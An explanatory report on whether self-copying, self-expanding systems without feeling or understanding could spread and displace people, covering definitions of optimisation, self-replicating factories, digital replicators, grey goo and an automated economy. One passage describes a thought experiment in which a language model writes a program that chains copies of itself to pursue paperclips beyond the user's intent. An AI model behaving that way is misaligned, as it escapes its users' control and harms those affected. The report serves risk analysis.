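# Long-run risks from optimising systems that expand without consciousness, understanding or agency

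## How feeling, understanding and aiming differ from optimising

An optimising system is a process that tends towards a small set of states from many starting points and returns to its course after a disturbance. Trees, thermostats, some markets and most people do this. Writing on the risks of advanced technology has mostly concerned systems that also think and plan. A smaller body of work, scattered across philosophy, biology, economics and AI safety, concerns optimising systems in which nothing feels, understands or intends anything, and whether they could spread, last for centuries and displace beings that do.

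Suppose a network of automatic mines, smelters and factories keeps running after its owners have died or lost track of it. Trucks carry ore to the smelters, the smelters supply the factories, and the factories make more trucks, diggers and factories. When a flood destroys a bridge, repair machines build another. The essayist Scott Alexander's "ascended economy", in which automated firms trade with one another and no longer serve any human purpose, is a larger version of the same idea. One can ask whether the network feels anything, understands what it is doing, aims at anything or optimises, and answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Whether it optimises is the easiest to check from outside, because an observer can disable a smelter and see whether output recovers. There might be no outward test for whether it feels anything.

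### The four properties

In *Sentience and Moral Status*, the philosopher David Chalmers equates consciousness with subjective experience, so a being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. Many writers use "sentience" to mean the same thing, though Chalmers notes that others use it only for pleasure and pain, or even for mere sensory responsiveness. Here it means consciousness in general, which need not include pleasant or unpleasant experiences. Chalmers imagines "philosophical Vulcans", who see, think and pursue projects but never feel happiness or suffering, and he holds that killing one would be roughly as bad as killing a human.

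Sapience covers understanding and reflective judgement. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe it as a set of capacities associated with higher intelligence, such as self-awareness and responsiveness to reasons. The most important capacity in the case of the mines is the ability to ask whether one's aims are worth having. A human manager left in charge would eventually ask who the steel was for.

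Agency is harder to pin down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry starts from the bare capacity to act, then gives the standard conception, on which action is intentional, and adds that beings incapable of intentional action seem to show genuine agency too. The sense used here is choosing actions because of their expected effects, and choosing differently if those effects would change. Two machines that Bostrom and Yudkowsky discuss fall on either side of that line. A toaster's purpose exists only in its designer's mind; nothing inside the toaster represents toast, and if someone puts a cloth in it, the cloth may catch fire. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, calculated where its moves would lead and picked those that tended towards a won game. Had the position been such that the same move lost, it would have picked another. (Goal-directedness is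 a looser notion, the degree to which one predicts a system's behaviour best by assuming that it pursues a goal, and researchers have proposed formal tests for it.)

Most of these properties can exist without the others. Bostrom and Yudkowsky report a common view that many animals have experiences but only humans have sapience. Deep Blue chose moves for their consequences, but it could not consider whether chess was worth playing, and hardly anyone thinks it felt anything. Chalmers considers "zombies", beings as much like humans as possible but without consciousness, and finds it at least arguable that they could have intelligence, rationality and agency. Someone who thinks that enough intelligence brings experience with it will reject that case. A patient who lies awake and paralysed has experiences but almost no way of acting on them. Agency also doesn't guarantee optimising in the sense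 defined above. A person throws a dart because of where it will probably land, but nothing corrects the dart's course if a gust of wind hits it after it leaves the hand.

A system's ability to rearrange the world depends on how well it optimises, but on the view that Chalmers favours without calling it obvious, things can go well or badly for the system itself only if it is conscious. On this view, a very capable society could be worth nothing to its members, like the one the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes, which is full of technical marvels but has nobody in it to benefit from them.

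### Flint's definition of an optimising system

This report uses the definition of an optimising system from Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization*. Such a system tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from any point in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and keeps that tendency despite perturbations. A configuration is a complete physical arrangement of the system's parts. Flint treats the optimiser and the thing it improves as one physical system, for example builders together with their building site, and looks at how that whole system evolves rather than trying to identify a separate optimiser. Mathematicians call this kind of system a dynamical system with an attractor.

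A ball rolling in a bowl is a minimal example of an optimising system (Flint uses a valley). The basin consists of every position inside the bowl, and the target is the bottom. A ball that is flicked while rolling still ends up at the bottom, unless it goes over the rim. It recovers from changes to its position and speed but from very little else. A cube in its place, for example, might stick to the side. Flint then adds a robot whose task is to get the ball down. The robot can lift the ball over a barrier on the slope, so the two together optimise more strongly than the ball alone. Flint sees no sharp line between the two cases, only a scale of increasing robustness. But the robot is vulnerable in a way that gravity is not, because altering one memory cell can disable it or reverse its task, so that it carries the ball to the highest point instead.

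In his example of a growing tree, Flint imagines a sealed block of space, a hundred metres on each side, containing soil, air and a single tree. Nearly every possible arrangement of those atoms is a haze of gas. The basin is the tiny fraction of arrangements that contain a living tree or a viable seed, and the target is the still smaller fraction in which the tree has reached full size. If the tree loses leaves or a branch, or is even cut at the base of its trunk, it grows towards full size again, though it will end up with a different shape. No single part directs this growth. Even the DNA does nothing without the cells around it, and damage to the copies in a few cells hardly affects the growth of the whole tree.

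A market price can settle at the level where supply matches demand without anyone knowing what that level is or wanting the price to reach it. Suppose that at a price of *p* the people of a town want 1,000 − 100*p* loaves a day and the bakers offer 200 + 100*p*. The two quantities match at a price of 4, with 600 loaves sold. At a price of 5, customers want 500 loaves and the bakers offer 700, so 200 go unsold and the price falls. At a price of 3 there are queues, and the price rises. Now let the price change each day by *k* times the gap between loaves wanted and loaves offered. That gap equals −200(*p* − 4), so each day multiplies the distance from 4 by 1 − 200*k*. With *k* at 0.001 the multiplier is 0.8, and a price that starts at 5 falls to about 4.33 after five days. With *k* above 0.01, each correction overshoots by more than the last, and the price never settles. In this toy model,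 whether the town contains an optimising system depends on how sharply its people respond to a shortage.

Flint compares such systems on three measures. Robustness is the range and size of the disturbances a system can absorb. Duality is how separable the optimising part is from the part it optimises, which is high for the robot and its ball and low for the tree. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change would give the system a new target. Changing a few memory cells would redirect the robot, but giving the tree differently shaped leaves would mean altering the genes in all its cells at once. The abandoned mines could fall almost anywhere on these measures. If one central computer ran them, a small change to its code might halt the network or turn it to some other product. If every site carried its own copy of the control rules, the network would be more like the tree, with no single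 place to intervene.

Flint accepts that an optimising system may follow a continuous gradient instead of moving towards a fixed end point. A person trying to get rich has no final target, for example, since a bank balance can always go higher. A network that keeps adding factories is in the same position. Any closed system runs down once its power source fails, so Flint suggests either assuming an outside supply of power or naming a time *T* and calling the system an optimising system up to *T*. A factory that repairs itself for ten years and then rusts is an optimising system only over those ten years.

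### The objection that it admits too much

If a ball in a bowl counts as optimising, the term may seem too broad to be useful. Philosophers of biology met this problem decades ago. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, explains that the philosopher Ernest Nagel identified goal-directed systems by their plasticity, meaning that they reach the same end from different starts and by different paths, and their persistence, meaning that they hold their course despite interference. The ball shows both. Nagel therefore added a requirement called orthogonality, meant to exclude whatever follows from simple physical law, which Okasha finds somewhat obscure. Lee and McShea's *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* offers a contrast that makes its purpose clearer. When a target ship moves, the sound reaching a homing torpedo changes, several parts of the torpedo respond to one another, and the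 rudder turns. The ball has no internal mechanism of that kind. Nagel's requirement leaves out little that matters for the present subject, since it excludes the ball but still includes the tree, the market and the mines.

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, the AI researcher Daniel Filan argues against definitions on which a system optimises for something if there is much more of it than there would be without the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, and Filan's liver keeps him alive to earn money, yet it seems wrong to call the cap an optimiser of water or the liver an optimiser of his bank balance. Such definitions can also miss real optimisers, as he argues in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, because removing an optimiser would change nothing if a backup stood ready to bring about the same result. Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap, because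 water that has got out of the bottle shows no tendency to go back in. On the liver, Flint argues that we can't always identify one part of a system as the optimiser, just as we can't say whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

Filan would judge whether a system is an optimiser by its internal workings. *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* quotes a definition of this kind from Hubinger and colleagues, in which an optimiser searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. That definition is useful for checking a program for hidden planning, but here it would exclude the tree and the bread market, along with most of the systems whose risks are in question. In a later review of his post, Filan wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody had produced a definition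 that handles his counterexamples and lets one tell from a system's mechanism whether it is an optimiser.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* instead measures how improbable an outcome is, given an ordering of outcomes by preference. This requires choosing an ordering, and *Draft introduction to optimization* concedes that if one declares whatever path a system followed to be the preferred one, everything optimises perfectly. Flint's version has a milder form of this problem, because "small" depends on how one counts configurations, and a careless modeller can enlarge the basin at will by adding variables that do nothing. In *Defining optimization*, the research group Dovetail acknowledges that no formal definition has gained acceptance. It still counts systems with attractors as optimisers, but finds them boring and is interested only in agents.

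Counting the ball as an optimising system seems the better choice here too, provided that nobody takes the label to mean that a system is dangerous, since even simple systems meet Flint's definition. Danger depends on how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand, including people's attempts to stop it, and on how much of the world it changes.

### Seven systems compared

| System | Consciousness | Sapience | Agency | Optimising |
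|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | No | No | No | Disputed |
| Thermostat, with heater and room | No, on most views | No | No, though some call it goal-directed | Yes |
| Bacterium | Disputed, most say no | No | Disputed | Yes |
| Natural selection | No | No | No | Disputed |
| Company | Disputed for the company itself | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |
| Current AI agent | Disputed | Disputed | Yes in the sense used here, disputed in stricter ones | Yes, on many tasks |
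| Person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for many aims |

The river is like the ball in the bowl, because rain that falls anywhere in the catchment ends up at the mouth. Whether that counts as goal-directed depends on whether one accepts Nagel's extra condition. There is deeper disagreement about the bacterium. The biologist Ernst Mayr, as Okasha reports, took reaching oxygen-rich water to be the goal of a bacterium's movement, whereas a sceptic would say that humans project such goals onto it. Fulda (2017), in *Natural Agency*, attributes the dispute to the assumption that agency presupposes cognition, which leaves a choice between treating bacteria as mere automata and crediting them with full-blown thought. He prefers an ecological account that requires neither. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, set a stricter standard, requiring that an action begin in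 relation to a goal, adapt to disturbance on the way, and end in a way that reflects success or failure. A thermostat clearly adapts, but it is much less clear that it meets the other two conditions.

Natural selection causes the most confusion. According to Okasha, biologists who accept Darwinism must reject the idea that evolution is itself goal-directed, but can still say that the organisms it produces are. Whether selection optimises is a separate question. Populations come to fit their surroundings from many starting points, but the traits that leave the most copies change whenever the surroundings or competitors change, so the target changes too. *Optimization principles, revisited* (2026) finds it unclear what evolution can teach us about optimisation at all.

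A company pursues profit and changes its plans when the expected returns change, which looks like agency. The dispute is over whether this agency belongs to the company or only to the people in it. Markets complicate the question. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* treats them as an outer layer of optimisation over firms, much as evolution is over organisms. For AI, the answers have become less settled over time. Bostrom and Yudkowsky reported wide agreement that the AI systems of their time had no moral status, but philosophers now argue about whether language models have experiences.

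### Parts and wholes

The claim that the parts of a system lack agency neither implies nor follows from the claim that the whole lacks it, though people often confuse the two.

Every part of the bread market is an agent. Bakers and customers choose for reasons and would choose differently if the consequences changed, yet none of them chooses the price of 4. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, sort catastrophes partly by whether the agency lies in humans, an AI, the interaction of several agents, or nowhere. They place arms races and the tragedy of the commons under interaction, because each party acts rationally but the result is one that none of them wanted. They argue that controlling any one party does not help in such cases and that prevention has to cover the whole society.

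Conversely, a system can plan even though none of its parts can. The brain is the most familiar example, since no single neuron plans anything. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* describes a thought experiment about a language model with no wants, no memory between runs and no ability to plan for more than a few seconds. A user asks it for a better way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow. It replies with a short program that queries the same model for ideas, queries it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code. If the user ran that program, according to the essay, copies of the model could end up calling one another, fixing errors and shutting down less efficient branches. The whole system would then pursue paperclips, although the model itself never came to want them. The thought experiment doesn't show how likely this outcome is, but today's AI agents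 are typically built in a similar way, with a program that repeatedly calls a language model and passes its output to other software.

Suppose an engineer inspects a network of abandoned mines that is still expanding, and finds that every controller is as simple as a thermostat. This would not tell her whether the network as a whole has agency. To find out, she would have to change the consequences of what it does, for example by making new smelters useless for further growth, and see whether it stops building them. Even if she found skilled planners at every site, the network might still be moving toward an outcome that none of them had chosen.

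Suppose that the network fails her test but keeps building. Could it repair itself and spread for centuries without anyone's help? How much agency would that require? And how does the danger it poses differ from that of a machine that understands its situation and plans?

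## What machines need in order to copy themselves, grow and last

A network of abandoned mines and smelters can outlast its owners only if it replaces machines as fast as they wear out, and it can spread only if it builds more machines than it loses. Robots that make robots are not enough. Freitas and Zachary (1981) report that in 1980 the Japanese firm Fujitsu Fanuc announced a robot-making plant that would run with only 100 supervisors, but a plant of that kind still buys its steel, its electricity and most of its components.

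### Von Neumann's automaton

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked what a machine must contain to build another like itself. In his design, the machine uses a plan in two ways. It first follows the plan to build a new body, then copies the plan symbol by symbol without interpreting it, so the plan never has to describe itself. This answered an old objection that no machine could copy itself because it would need a plan of itself, and that plan, being part of the machine, would have to contain a plan of the plan, and so on without end.

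*Von Neumann and Natural Selection* sets out the parts of the scheme. A constructor, A, builds whatever machine a description specifies. A copier, B, duplicates any description. A controller, C, directs the other two and moves the descriptions around. If Φ(X) stands for the description of a machine X, the complete system is A + B + C together with Φ(A + B + C). It reproduces in four steps:

1. B makes three copies of the description, destroying the original as it reads.
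2. A follows one copy, using it up, and builds a new A + B + C.
3. C hands the second copy to the new machine, which can now reproduce in its turn.
4. The parent keeps the third copy and can start again.

Living cells work in much the same way. They translate DNA into proteins and separately copy it for their daughter cells. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) points out that von Neumann drew this distinction before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

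Von Neumann described the scheme in two settings. In the informal one, a machine moves about in a sea of spare parts, picks one up, checks it against the next instruction, and throws it back if it is the wrong kind. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, note that it does this "without really understanding what it is doing". In the formal setting, the machine is a pattern on an endless grid of squares. Each square has 29 possible states and changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. This setting let von Neumann prove that the pattern copies itself.

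The constructor follows any description it receives, which is how a virus can make a cell produce more viruses. Because the constructor works from the description, a changed symbol there passes to every descendant, as long as A, B and C still work. Damage to the machine's body, such as a bent arm, is not inherited.

Computing power alone doesn't make a machine able to reproduce. Cotler and colleagues constructed a grid world in which moving processors can carry out any computation, but each halts if it meets another processor or enters a square that another has marked. They proved that nothing in this world can replicate by their definition, because no processor can pass information into another's territory. A computer sealed in the abandoned mine's control room would be similarly unable to reproduce, however capable it was.

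How much a machine must do to copy itself also depends on what counts as a part. Freitas and Gilbreath imagine a robot that "reproduces" by putting a fuse into another robot that is complete except for the fuse. Von Neumann knew about this problem, and *From Idea to Reality* quotes his advice to choose parts "neither too large nor too small". Even so, his floating machine finds every part it needs ready-made. A real one would have to extract metal from ore and make its motors from that metal.

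### Closure and the lunar factory

A production system's closure is the share of its parts, materials and repairs that it supplies for itself. *Are self replicating machines feasible* calls nearly complete closure of matter, energy and information the most critical issue for self-replication. A self-replicating factory has to make each of its components and the tools that make them, generate its own power, and control every step.

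NASA examined the problem in a 1980 summer study, edited by Freitas and Gilbreath. The team proposed landing a 100-tonne "seed" factory on the Moon. Paving robots would lay a floor of basalt slabs, and mining robots would dig a ring-shaped pit around it. Chemical plants would separate the soil into useful elements, casting and laser machines would shape the parts, and other robots would assemble them under a roof of solar cells. The seed would cover a disc 120 metres across. The team chose 100 tonnes partly because it roughly matched the lunar payload of four Apollo missions, and partly because some equipment cannot shrink much further. An acid-leaching plant, for example, has to weigh about a tonne. The team's estimates for the subsystems add up to between 63 and 146 tonnes.

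The team assumed that the seed could copy itself in one year and estimated masses to fit, rather than deriving the time from a working design. The copying time greatly affects growth. If the first of ten working years is spent setting up and every factory then makes one copy of itself a year, there are 512 factories at the end. If each copy took three years, there would be eight. The team also considered a faster scheme in which all existing factories work together on the next one, so that two finish it in half a year and three in a third of a year. That gives 12,367 factories after ten working years, with an output of more than 1.2 million tonnes a year. The team's table allows two calendar years for each working year, presumably because the factory runs on sunlight and the lunar night lasts two weeks, so ten working years take twenty calendar years.

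The study's best-known closure figure, 90 to 96%, comes from earlier work on space factories that did not copy themselves. The missing 4 to 10% was made up of "vitamin parts", the engineers' term for items such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make.

Suppose a system makes 96% of its own mass. Each tonne of new equipment then contains 40 kilograms of imports, so one imported tonne supports 1/0.04 = 25 tonnes of equipment. If the system made 90% of its mass, the figure would be 10 tonnes, and at 99% it would be 100. The supply of imports therefore limits growth, however fast the factories could copy themselves. With 10 tonnes of imports a year, the 96% system can add at most 250 tonnes a year, so it grows steadily instead of doubling. To keep up with the fast scheme in its tenth working year, Earth would have to send about 50,000 tonnes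 of parts that year, the payload of some 2,000 Apollo missions.

A system that is 96% closed also can't last without its supplier. If the abandoned mines lost their source of computer chips and 5% of their working controllers failed each year, half would be gone after about 14 years, however much steel was in stock. The 96% is measured by mass, which is misleading here because the missing 4% includes the parts that control the rest.

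A self-copying factory would have to process far more soil to get the last few percent of its material than to get the rest. The NASA team calculated how much lunar soil a factory would need for each kilogram of its own mass. A factory containing the 84 elements that American industry used would need 2,984 kilograms to supply itself with all of them, because some are so rare on the Moon. The team's own design used 18 common elements and needed only 45 kilograms. Both could get more than 90% of their material from 2 to 14 kilograms of soil. The team concluded that it might be cheaper to import the last 5 to 10%, and that a factory meant to do without imports should use elements that are common where it lands. These calculations cover only raw elements, and a factory with all the silicon it needs might still be unable to make a chip.

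Finished parts are hard to supply in full because each machine added to make a missing part has parts of its own, which may need further machines. If making each part requires, on average, 0.9 parts that were not yet on the list, an initial list of 1,000 parts grows to 1,000 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10,000 and stops. If the average is one or more, the list never stops growing. Human industry as a whole can make all its own machines, using its existing machines and workers, while individual firms trade for the parts they don't make. Freitas and Gilbreath described the minimum size of a self-sufficient "machine economy" as unknown.

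A self-copying industry could start with low closure, importing many of its parts, and gradually make more of them itself. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) estimates that 12 tonnes of equipment, landed on the Moon over about 20 years, could start such an industry, which would eventually need no imports. People would operate the machines remotely at first and hand over control later, keeping the system under human control for most of the period in which it became able to run without them. The plan ends with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots, or as much as 40,000 tonnes in a faster version. These figures come from simple modelling, not from working hardware.

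### When copies begin to differ

The copies described so far have been identical to their parents. In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions under which a population evolves by natural selection: its members differ in their traits, members with different traits leave different numbers of offspring, and offspring resemble their parents in those traits. These conditions don't require genes, feeling, understanding or aims. Factories that carry von Neumann's kind of description could meet all three.

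An equation that George Price published in the same year gives the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next:

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*W* + E(*wd*)/*W*

*z* is the trait, *w* is the number of copies a member leaves, *W* is the average of *w*, and *d* is the difference in the trait between a member's offspring and the member itself. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when members with more of the trait leave more copies, and E is the average over the parents. The first term measures selection, and the second measures how transmission changes the trait, for better or worse.

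Suppose four factories each spend a share *z* of their output on making new factories, and each leaves *w* copies before it wears out. Two spend 0.2 and leave one copy each, and the other two spend 0.6 and leave three copies each. The average of *z* is 0.4 and the average of *w* is 2. The covariance is the average of *wz*, which is 1.0, minus 2 × 0.4, or 0.2, so the selection term is 0.2/2 = 0.1. A direct count gives the same increase, since the next generation has two factories at 0.2 and six at 0.6, with an average of 0.5. No factory has changed its own share, but the population now puts a larger share of its output into expansion and a smaller share into whatever the owners wanted.

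If copying is inaccurate and each new factory's share is 0.05 lower than its parent's, the second term is −0.05 and the average rises only to 0.45. If the loss is 0.1 per copy, the two terms cancel and the average stays the same despite selection.

### The error threshold

Manfred Eigen, a chemist who studied the earliest self-copying molecules, showed in 1971 that copying errors also limit how long a description can be. If a description has *L* symbols and each has a chance *u* of being miscopied, the chance of a perfect copy is (1 − *u*)^*L*, which is very close to e^(−*uL*). When an intact machine leaves *s* times as many offspring as a damaged one, intact machines can persist in the population only if *s* × e^(−*uL*) is greater than 1, so *L* must be less than ln(*s*)/*u*.

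With a selective advantage *s* of 10 and an error rate *u* of one in a million per symbol, the limit on the description's length is about 2.3 million symbols. Any longer description decays, because errors build up faster than selection removes them. Doubling the advantage to 20 raises the limit only to 3 million, whereas a tenfold improvement in accuracy raises it to 23 million. Freitas and Gilbreath estimated that describing their seed factory would take 272 billion bits. If every bit mattered and *s* were 10, the copier could make no more than about one error in 120 billion bits without the description decaying.

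The formula is a simplification because it assumes one best version and treats every change as harmful. It should also leave symbols that do nothing out of *L*. In practice, engineers can reduce *u* easily. Each machine could keep three copies of its description and settle every symbol by majority vote. If errors are independent, two copies are wrong at the same place with a probability of about 3*u*², or three in a trillion. This raises the limit to roughly 770 billion symbols, which is enough for the lunar factory, but it takes three times the memory.

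In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) cites the engineer Eric Drexler for the idea of encrypting a replicator's control system so that almost any random change would destroy the machine. He argues that combining this with error correction could make replicators "evolution-proof". Error correction makes variants rare, and encryption ensures that the few that arise do not work. Encryption alone would make Eigen's problem worse, because no symbol could change harmlessly any more.

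A population of such machines would fail Lewontin's first condition, at least in its descriptions. It would not drift from its original purpose, breed faster and faster variants or adapt by selection. The machines could still respond to anything their program provides for, as a thermostat responds to cold, but they could never acquire a response that the designers had left out. If the ore changed to a type that the smelters couldn't handle, every factory of that design would stop.

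Repair is less affected, because it normally means restoring a machine to a known design, and an accurate description should make that easier. Freitas and Zachary list repair and evolution as separate abilities. But a system that blocks every departure from its design would also block useful improvised repairs, such as fitting slightly thicker aluminium wire when a robot has run out of copper. The safeguard that keeps a network from turning into something else may therefore also shorten its life.

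Bostrom himself doubts that error-correcting codes would be enough to prevent new variants. He is thinking mainly of digital minds, which could change by combining modules in new ways, adding abilities, learning or maturing. None of these changes is a copying error, so an error-correcting code wouldn't catch them. Preventing them all might require a completely static society. His doubts apply only partly to factories. A fleet of identical smelters that never learns might stay the same for a very long time. But if the smelters' controllers learn from experience and share what they learn, they have a second way to pass on changes, which encryption wouldn't block.

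### Programs that begin to copy themselves

Most of the evidence that copying and selection can continue without a designer's help comes from software. In Tierra, a system that the ecologist Thomas Ray described in 1991, programs competed for memory and processor time. Ray wrote the first program, an 80-instruction "ancestor" that copied itself, and random errors then produced variants. Parasites of 45 instructions soon appeared, which lacked the code for copying and used a neighbour's. Later, programs only 22 instructions long could copy themselves independently.

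*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) reports that self-copying programs can arise from random ones, without a self-copying ancestor. The researchers filled a computer's memory with 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each, written in a language with ten instructions, two of which copy a byte from one place to another. In each round the computer joined the programs in random pairs, ran the combined code, which could overwrite itself, and split it again. The programs had no task and were not scored. In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds. When the researchers stopped after 128 rounds, such programs had taken over in only 3 of 1,000 runs, which means few of them had been there from the start. Takeovers were about as common without random mutation, and the researchers concluded that self-copying programs arose mainly because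 programs modified themselves and one another.

Some of the same researchers have since changed their account. The 2024 experiments could detect a replicator only once it had spread. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), working in *BFF*, used a direct test, which runs a program against random partners for several generations and checks whether it still produces copies of itself. Interacting programs produced their first replicator after about 5 million programs on average, compared with 29 million when programs were drawn completely at random. Random drawing took only 450,000 programs when half of the bytes came from the list of instructions, and 94,000 when the researchers added one more useful value to that list. When they restricted how far programs could build on earlier copying, replicators still appeared but no longer took over. Replicators therefore seem to need interaction to spread,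 but chance alone can produce the first one if the mix of bytes is right. However, the researchers chose that mix, and they used a language where a single instruction copies a byte.

Whether replicators arise depends heavily on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, which has just one instruction, and saw no replicators after billions of executions. The shortest one they could write by hand took 60 of the 64 bytes. They then designed a variant that allowed a 25-byte replicator, but none arose there either. In both cases a hand-written replicator, once added, often took over quickly, so a system where replicators spread easily can still be very unlikely to produce one.

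In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) asked whether such replicators could also evolve to do something useful. They began with 524,288 random 32-byte programs in the machine code of the Z80, a real microprocessor, and divided them into 32 groups, each with its own polynomial to calculate. A program that gave correct answers was always picked to run with a partner, unless the researchers penalised it for running time. Programs that didn't give correct answers had a 30% chance. Being picked gave a program a chance to copy itself, but it needed its own code to do so. Over a million rounds, copying and calculating evolved together.

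The first replicators to spread filled all 32 bytes with copying instructions, and the number of solved tasks fell as they displaced programs that could calculate. A second kind, which used a block-copy instruction and needed only a few bytes, then replaced them, and the number of solved tasks rose again. The compact kind also survived mutation better, as Eigen's formula predicts, because it had fewer symbols that mattered. It also took over when there were no tasks, but more slowly. When the researchers removed the block-copy instructions, programs evolved a copying loop instead, though this change was complete only when there were tasks to solve. Populations that worked on a single hard task made no progress unless they had occasional contact with groups that had solved easier ones.

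These experiments are strong evidence that replication and selection don't require a plan or a planner, but we can infer much less from them about factories. One of these programs copies itself just by writing 32 or 64 bytes over its neighbour. The researchers' computer supplies the memory, electricity and interpreter, and the program never has to repair or replace them. In the NASA team's terms, matter and energy closure are provided from outside, as in von Neumann's sea of spare parts. The lunar factory's description is about 500 million times as long as a 64-byte program, and every bit of it would correspond to something that has to be mined, melted or machined. A description that long won't arise by chance, so people, or machines that can design, would have to build the first factory.

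### Grey goo

The best-known fear about physical replicators is "grey goo". In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described machines the size of bacteria that could build copies of themselves atom by atom, and warned that a tough, omnivorous kind might reduce the living world to dust. If one such machine and its descendants doubled in number every hour without limit, there would be more than 10^21 of them after three days.

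Robert Freitas, who had worked on the lunar factory, studied what would limit microscopic machines that copy themselves by consuming living matter in his 2000 paper *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators*. The replicators would need energy and the right chemical elements, and a shortage in living tissue of any element they needed would hold them back. They could spread no faster than they could travel. They would also give off heat. Freitas assumed that turning a kilogram of living matter into machines takes about 100 megajoules. On that basis, replicators that worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere.

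A rough check gives a similar answer. The dry mass of all living things is about 10^15 kilograms, so converting it would release about 10^23 joules. Spread over 20 months and the whole surface of the Earth, that is nearly 4 watts per square metre, about as much extra heat as a doubling of carbon dioxide traps. Converting it in 20 days would release more than 100 watts per square metre, nearly half of what the Earth absorbs from the Sun. The heat from fast replicators would therefore reveal them, and Freitas thought that vigilant monitoring could detect even slow ones early. His limits on speed give people time to respond, but whether that is enough depends on whether anyone is watching and has something that works against the machines.

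Drexler later played down the danger of an accident. In *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that nanotechnology does not need free-living replicators. A desktop factory of fixed molecular machinery could make products, including parts for more factories, but could not move about, feed on natural materials or mutate. They thought that a dangerous replicator would be difficult to build and bring little commercial benefit, and that governments should prohibit building one. They worried more about weapons, which would be easier to build and more likely to attract investment.

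The desktop factory's design uses low closure as a safeguard, whereas the lunar engineers tried to eliminate vitamin parts. The factory depends on materials that it cannot make or find for itself, so whoever supplies them can stop it. This safeguard works only while the supplier is willing to cut off a paying customer and no automated process has taken over the supplier's job.

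## An economy without human workers, buyers or owners

In *Ascended Economy?*, Alexander (2016) imagines an economy in which automation has replaced every human supplier and customer. He credits the philosopher Nick Land as his inspiration and borrows some assumptions from the economist Robin Hanson, who had described a fast-growing economy run by digital copies of human minds. Alexander keeps the fast growth but leaves out the copied minds.

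His example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. Eventually, a parent buys one of the cars to take a child to football practice. The company pursues profit, but everyone involved wants it for the sake of something else.

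Alexander then removes these people one group at a time. A program that breeds and selects battery designs replaces the inventor, robots replace the workers, business software replaces the chief executive, and an investment fund run by an algorithm replaces the shareholders. Finally the car buyers disappear, and the company sells its batteries for use in trucks that carry raw materials between other automated firms. Once every firm has changed this way, automated banks lend to automated companies that supply more automated companies. Such an economy could open mines, build roads and perhaps reach other planets. It would show all the usual signs of growth even though nobody wanted anything it did or made.

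Profit explains most of these steps, because a firm that replaces an expensive manager with a cheap program earns more. But no firm gains by losing its customers, so the car buyers can disappear from this economy only if other buyers replace them and have something to pay with.

Turchin and Denkenberger cite Alexander's economy as a possible case of distributed, non-agential superintelligence. In their account, market forces create this economy, which does not need people to exist and could gradually push them out. It may not require superintelligence, though, since Alexander's answer to who would buy things involves two companies that need hardly any intelligence.

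### Steel for robots, robots for steel

Alexander imagines two companies, one that buys steel to make mining robots and another that buys mining robots to produce steel. Each accepts payment in money or in the other's product. He worries that the two could settle into a stable loop and keep expanding whether or not anyone else wanted steel or robots.

He gives no figures, but suppose a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to build, produces 4 tonnes of steel a year and lasts five years. In a year, 100 robots produce 400 tonnes, enough for 40 new robots. If a fifth of the original 100 wear out that year, 120 robots remain. At that rate, the stock grows by 20% a year without any human buyers and reaches about 900,000 robots after fifty years.

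If robots last only two years, half of them wear out each year. The loop gains 40 robots and loses 50, so it shrinks by 10% a year. Growth also stops if the robots last five years but the owners take half the steel, because the 20 new robots only replace the 20 that wear out. Spreading the wear differently over a robot's life would change the speed of growth but not the points at which it stops. A robot produces 20 tonnes of steel in five years, enough to build two more, but only 8 tonnes in two years, which is less than went into it.

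The same limits apply to prices. If we ignore interest, any price between 10 and 20 tonnes per robot leaves both companies better off. If robots last only two years, no price benefits both companies, so the trade ends.

Economists have a general version of this test, based on Wassily Leontief's input-output tables, which list how much of each good industries use up to make one unit of every other good. If *A* is the table and *x* the list of quantities produced, then *Ax* is what production uses up. An economy is productive if some *x* exceeds *Ax* for every good, meaning that it can make more of every good than it uses up. If there are two goods, each needed only to make the other, the economy is productive when the two requirements multiply to less than one. A robot uses up 10 tonnes of steel, and a tonne of steel uses up a twentieth of a robot, which gives 0.5. Half of every tonne therefore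 replaces the steel used to produce it, and the other half is available for growth or for the owners. With the two-year robot, a tonne uses up an eighth of a robot, so the product is 1.25 and the loop cannot sustain itself.

Robots also need chips, motors, electricity and spare parts. If the loop has to make all of these itself, and doing so takes the equivalent of 6 more tonnes of steel per robot, each robot takes 16 tonnes in total. A hundred robots can then build only 25 a year, and growth falls from 20% to 5%. If the extra requirement is 10 tonnes per robot, growth stops. An industry that grows fast while people sell it chips might therefore shrink if it had to make its own, even with the necessary know-how.

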